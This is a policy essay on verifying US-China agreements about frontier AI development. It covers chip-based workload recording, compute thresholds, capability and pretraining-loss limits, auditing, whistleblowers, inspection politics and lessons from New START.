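The best-known plan for **chips that record their work** comes from Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, and works as follows:

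1. Each chip occasionally saves a coded fingerprint of the model in its memory.
2. The developer keeps a record of the training run, including the data, the settings and intermediate versions of the model.
3. Inspectors choose chips at random, and the developer has to explain each fingerprint with a matching record.
4. The two sides check, without revealing the model, that training from the record would really produce that fingerprint.

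Random checks can detect a violation by sampling a small share of a country's chips. If a country has a million chips and uses 32,000 of them for a forbidden run, each chip that inspectors pick has a 3.2% chance of having taken part. They would need to examine about 93 chips for a 95% chance of finding one that did. For a run using a tenth as many chips, they would need to examine about 935. This assumes that every chip is on the list and that no records are false.

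The second assumption is harder to meet because the inspectors have to trust the chips. Baker and colleagues list untrusted suppliers among the severe security problems. In July 2025, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia over suspected back doors in a chip sold to Chinese customers. Nvidia denied that the chip had any. Chinese officials would not welcome an American chip that records its work for foreign inspectors, and American officials would be as suspicious of a Huawei one. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) describes a way to avoid having to trust the chips by recording the traffic between a data centre and the outside world.

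The fourth step of Shavit's plan is a form of cryptographic proof. Dong writes in *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises*, on Tsinghua University's website, that cryptography can already show outsiders that something happened without revealing a model or its data. This is true of small computations, but in 2023 Shavit found purely cryptographic methods far too slow for the largest training runs and therefore proposed partial retraining. Baker and colleagues think partial retraining would probably require a separate group of computers that both sides trust.

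These tools could also check a rule about content. Shavit suggests examining whether training data contains code for cyberattacks, and the same check could confirm that a developer had removed foreign news reports. Inspectors can use these methods without defining safety only if the rule they are checking doesn't depend on a definition.

**Joint testing** requires agreement on what safety means, because testers have to decide which answers or actions count as failures. They must also make sure that the developer has given them the right model, which *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) treats as a separate verification goal.

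**Whistleblowers** can expose violations without any new technology. Wasil and colleagues cite the US Securities and Exchange Commission, which pays informants 10% to 30% of the penalties that result from their information. Three people shared $83 million for exposing misuse of customers' money at Merrill Lynch, which settled the case for $415 million in 2016. A hidden training run on 32,000 chips would involve many people, any of whom might report it. But Baker and colleagues point out that whether whistleblowing works depends on how many people know and how loyal they are.

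Researchers disagree somewhat about how close verification is to working. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Verification for International AI Governance* concludes that governments could verify rules on AI work in data centres within a few years if they made a serious effort. Baker and colleagues expect cheats to get around the chip-based and sensor-based methods until much more research is done. The two views are compatible, because Baker and colleagues are judging the methods that exist now rather than what investment could achieve.

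David (in Somerville) (2026), a self-described non-expert, writes in the overview *Recent work on AI workload verification* that if governments agreed to pause AI training today, they would probably have to shut down data centres and rely on inspectors and satellites. Better verification tools would let the data centres reopen for permitted work, so governments would give up less by joining an agreement.

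### Strong models below the limit

The worked example has a serious weakness, because its limit would have allowed some Claude models that were among the most capable in the world when they came out. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, says that most of the Claude models the company released in 2026 used fewer than 10²⁶ operations in training, counting the later stages as well as the first, and that many used considerably fewer (Radar Digital, *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's*, 2026).

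backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, a post on the forum LessWrong, calls this really bad news for agreements that rely on checking computing power. A reply points out that Kaplan's figure covers "most" models, so Anthropic's very largest may still have exceeded the limit. A rule at 10²⁶ might therefore catch some of the strongest models and miss others that are nearly as good.

Anthropic has proposed lowering the legal threshold to 10²⁵ FLOPs, the level at which the EU already presumes that a model carries systemic risk. IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026) reports that Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish expects the change to affect the company more than most developers, because it believes its training is more efficient. Anthropic can't be sure of this, since AI companies generally keep their training compute secret.

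A lower threshold works well enough for a company whose location is known, but it is much less useful against a secret project, which could stay under it with 3,200 chips and about 3 MW of power. Training also keeps getting more efficient. If the computing needed for a given ability fell by two-thirds each year, a model that took 32,000 chips 90 days to train would need about 3,600 chips over the same period two years later. Governments would have to keep lowering the threshold while the sites became harder to find.

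One of the strictest proposals, by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), is for a coalition led by the United States and China to prevent the premature creation of superintelligence. Their draft agreement bans training above 10²⁴ operations, according to Koopmanschap and Barten, and requires monitoring of any cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s. It also restricts dangerous AI research, which would help stop the amount of computing needed to build superintelligence from shrinking further, but someone would have to define which research is dangerous.

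### What could replace a computing limit?

Governments could limit what a model can do, regardless of how its developer trained it. They might agree, for example, that no company may release a model that can carry out a cyberattack on a power grid by itself. Such a limit is closer to what governments fear than a limit on training, and it would cover models trained with little computing power. But it requires an agreed definition of the danger, a test for it and access to the model.

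Checking compliance may require extensive access. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) describes an outside check on one part of an Anthropic risk report. The reviewers asked the company more than two dozen questions, and the risk report relied heavily on unpublished evidence such as internal tests and monitoring. An American company is unlikely to show such evidence to Chinese officials, and a Chinese company would object to showing it to American officials. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) adds that measuring the abilities of the most advanced models is still difficult, even with access.

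Pretraining loss might avoid some of these problems. It measures how well a model predicts text after the first stage of training, and lower numbers are better. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested in November 2026 that companies agree on a series of limits and pass each one only when they can understand and monitor their models well enough. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), Anthropic's chief science officer welcomes the idea and publishes the company's figures, but warns of drawbacks.

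Inspectors can measure loss without defining safety. However, loss doesn't reflect the second stage of training, in which models learn to write code and solve problems, so two models with the same loss could differ greatly in hacking ability. Inspectors would also need access to the unfinished model. Deciding what counts as "understand and monitor well enough" is itself a judgement about safety.

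*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) suggests limiting the share of a company's computing that goes into making models more capable. Companies would log their work, and an independent auditor would check the logs. Dean and Larsen think strong auditing could keep the error to about 6%, even if companies tried hard to cheat.

This scheme depends on sorting work into categories. In its example, 19% of a company's computing goes to serving customers, 64% to research on capabilities, 4% to other research and 4% to "safeguard classifiers", which are programs that block dangerous requests or answers. A Chinese company could reasonably count its political filters as safeguard classifiers, because Chinese rules treat them as safety measures, and then count work on censorship as a contribution to slowing AI down. That mistake would do little harm, since running a filter doesn't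 make a model more capable, but research on making models obey instructions would be harder to classify.

### Secrecy, inspectors and informants

Political systems can obstruct verification even when a rule contains no disputed words. In China, the same data centre may serve an AI company, the police and the censors. Foreign inspectors looking for hidden AI training might see how the state watches its citizens, so Chinese officials could refuse them entry in the name of political security.

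China would also give up more secrecy than the United States if both declared their chips. Researchers can learn much about American data centres from building permits and company documents, but Koopmanschap and Barten note that Epoch AI could attribute 1.12 million of the chips without a known owner only to China as a whole.

Independent auditors are scarce in both countries. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) warns that companies' self-reports don't replace outside checks. Anthropic plans to give evaluators from several organisations access similar to that of its own risk staff, according to *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, but the arrangement is voluntary. The Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* counts at least eight official bodies in China with an interest in AI and finds that none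 has clear authority to evaluate the risks of the most advanced models. A Chinese testing firm that depends on the state for business would also find it hard to report that the state was cheating.

Whistleblowers would face the greatest danger. A Chinese engineer who told foreign inspectors about a secret data centre could go to prison for revealing state secrets, and an American who told Chinese inspectors about a classified project could also go to prison. Americans who report a company's wrongdoing to a domestic regulator have more protection, and they can also turn to a free press. Wasil and colleagues suggest interviewing staff regularly, so that nobody has to approach inspectors first. The interviews would help only if both governments promised not to punish honest answers, and an engineer in Beijing would have little reason to believe such a promise.

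American resistance to inspection is also strong, and it predates talks on AI agreements. In 2001 the United States rejected a draft inspection system for the Biological Weapons Convention, arguing that it would endanger defence research and companies' secrets without catching cheats. Biology laboratories, like data centres, are numerous and have many peaceful uses, so American officials could easily make the same argument about AI. The Trump administration's rejection of global governance makes this likely. Private companies own most American data centres and could challenge intrusive inspections in court.

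Some Chinese experts are nevertheless willing to discuss verification. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026), a paper by Chinese and Western researchers, examines how to turn broad goals into specific claims that the other side can check. It acknowledges that the methods vary in maturity and that any arrangement would need to involve public authorities. The paper shows that Chinese scholars are allowed to discuss verification, but not that Beijing would admit inspectors.

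### What New START checked

The United States and Russia inspected each other's nuclear forces under New START, a treaty that took effect in 2011 and limited each side to 1,550 deployed warheads. They exchanged lists of missiles, bombers and bases twice a year and gave each missile its own number. Each side could carry out up to 18 inspections a year at short notice. When inspectors counted the warheads on a missile, their hosts could keep the warheads covered to hide the design. Both sides also monitored each other by satellite and promised not to interfere with the other's satellites.

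To avoid a difficult question, the two governments also counted each heavy bomber as one warhead, although it could carry many more. Nobody thought this was accurate, but both sides could apply the rule in the same way. An AI agreement could similarly count computing operations without claiming that the number measures danger.

AI would be harder to inspect than nuclear missiles in some ways. A warhead counted in 2011 was still one warhead ten years later, whereas the same number of computing operations produces a stronger model as methods improve. Missiles have no civilian use, while banks, hospitals and universities use AI chips. Building another missile takes a factory that satellites might detect, but anyone with access to a finished model can copy it in secret.

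Baker (2023) is more hopeful in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, concluding that, with preparation, the foreseeable difficulties would be no worse than those nuclear inspectors have handled. The preparation would include secure ways to check chips and an early, incomplete inspection system that governments could quickly expand. Bucknall and colleagues note that American and Soviet scientists prepared similarly for later nuclear agreements by testing verification methods together. But Baker wrote before it was clear how little computing some leading models would need, a problem nuclear inspectors never faced.

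New START also shows how much inspection depends on politics, even when both governments agree on what a warhead is. The visits stopped in March 2020 because of the pandemic, and Russia refused to resume them in 2022, after its full-scale invasion of Ukraine. Russia suspended its participation in 2023, and the treaty expired in February 2026.

### Promises that governments could check now

| Possible promise | Could a rival check it now? | Main difficulty |
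|---|---|---|
| Declare every data centre above 10 MW | Mostly | Deliberately hidden sites |
| Keep a named data centre switched off | Yes, with inspectors or power readings | Permission to enter |
| Train no model above 10²⁶ operations at declared sites | Partly | Telling training from other work |
| Train no such model anywhere | No | Unregistered chips |
| Release no model above an agreed level of hacking ability | Only with access to the model | Secrets, and the definition of the level |
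| Prevent public chatbots from giving certain answers | Mostly, by asking them | Agreement on which answers |
| Leave the decision to use nuclear weapons to humans | No | Secret launch procedures |

Public chatbots are among the easiest things on the list to check, although governments disagree most about what chatbots should say. Anyone can ask one a question and save the answer, while a secret training run may leave no visible trace. A vague promise about content would therefore be especially risky, because another government could easily collect examples of supposed violations. If the United States promised to prevent "harmful information", China could collect a thousand answers it considered harmful within a day.

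A promise to declare large data centres is the best place to start. Each government could already check much of the other's list by satellite, so neither would have to rely entirely on trust, and officials could leave the word "safety" out of the agreement. The promise wouldn't limit AI by itself, but the list would give later inspectors sites to visit, and an undeclared large data centre would be a clear breach.

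The next step could be a trial in which each country opens one civilian data centre to the other's inspectors and lets them test power sensors. The hosts could choose a site without military work or valuable models. Inspectors would learn how many false alarms the sensors raise on thousands of chips, and the hosts would learn which secrets the readings reveal. Neither government could honestly promise a worldwide limit on training until it knew both.
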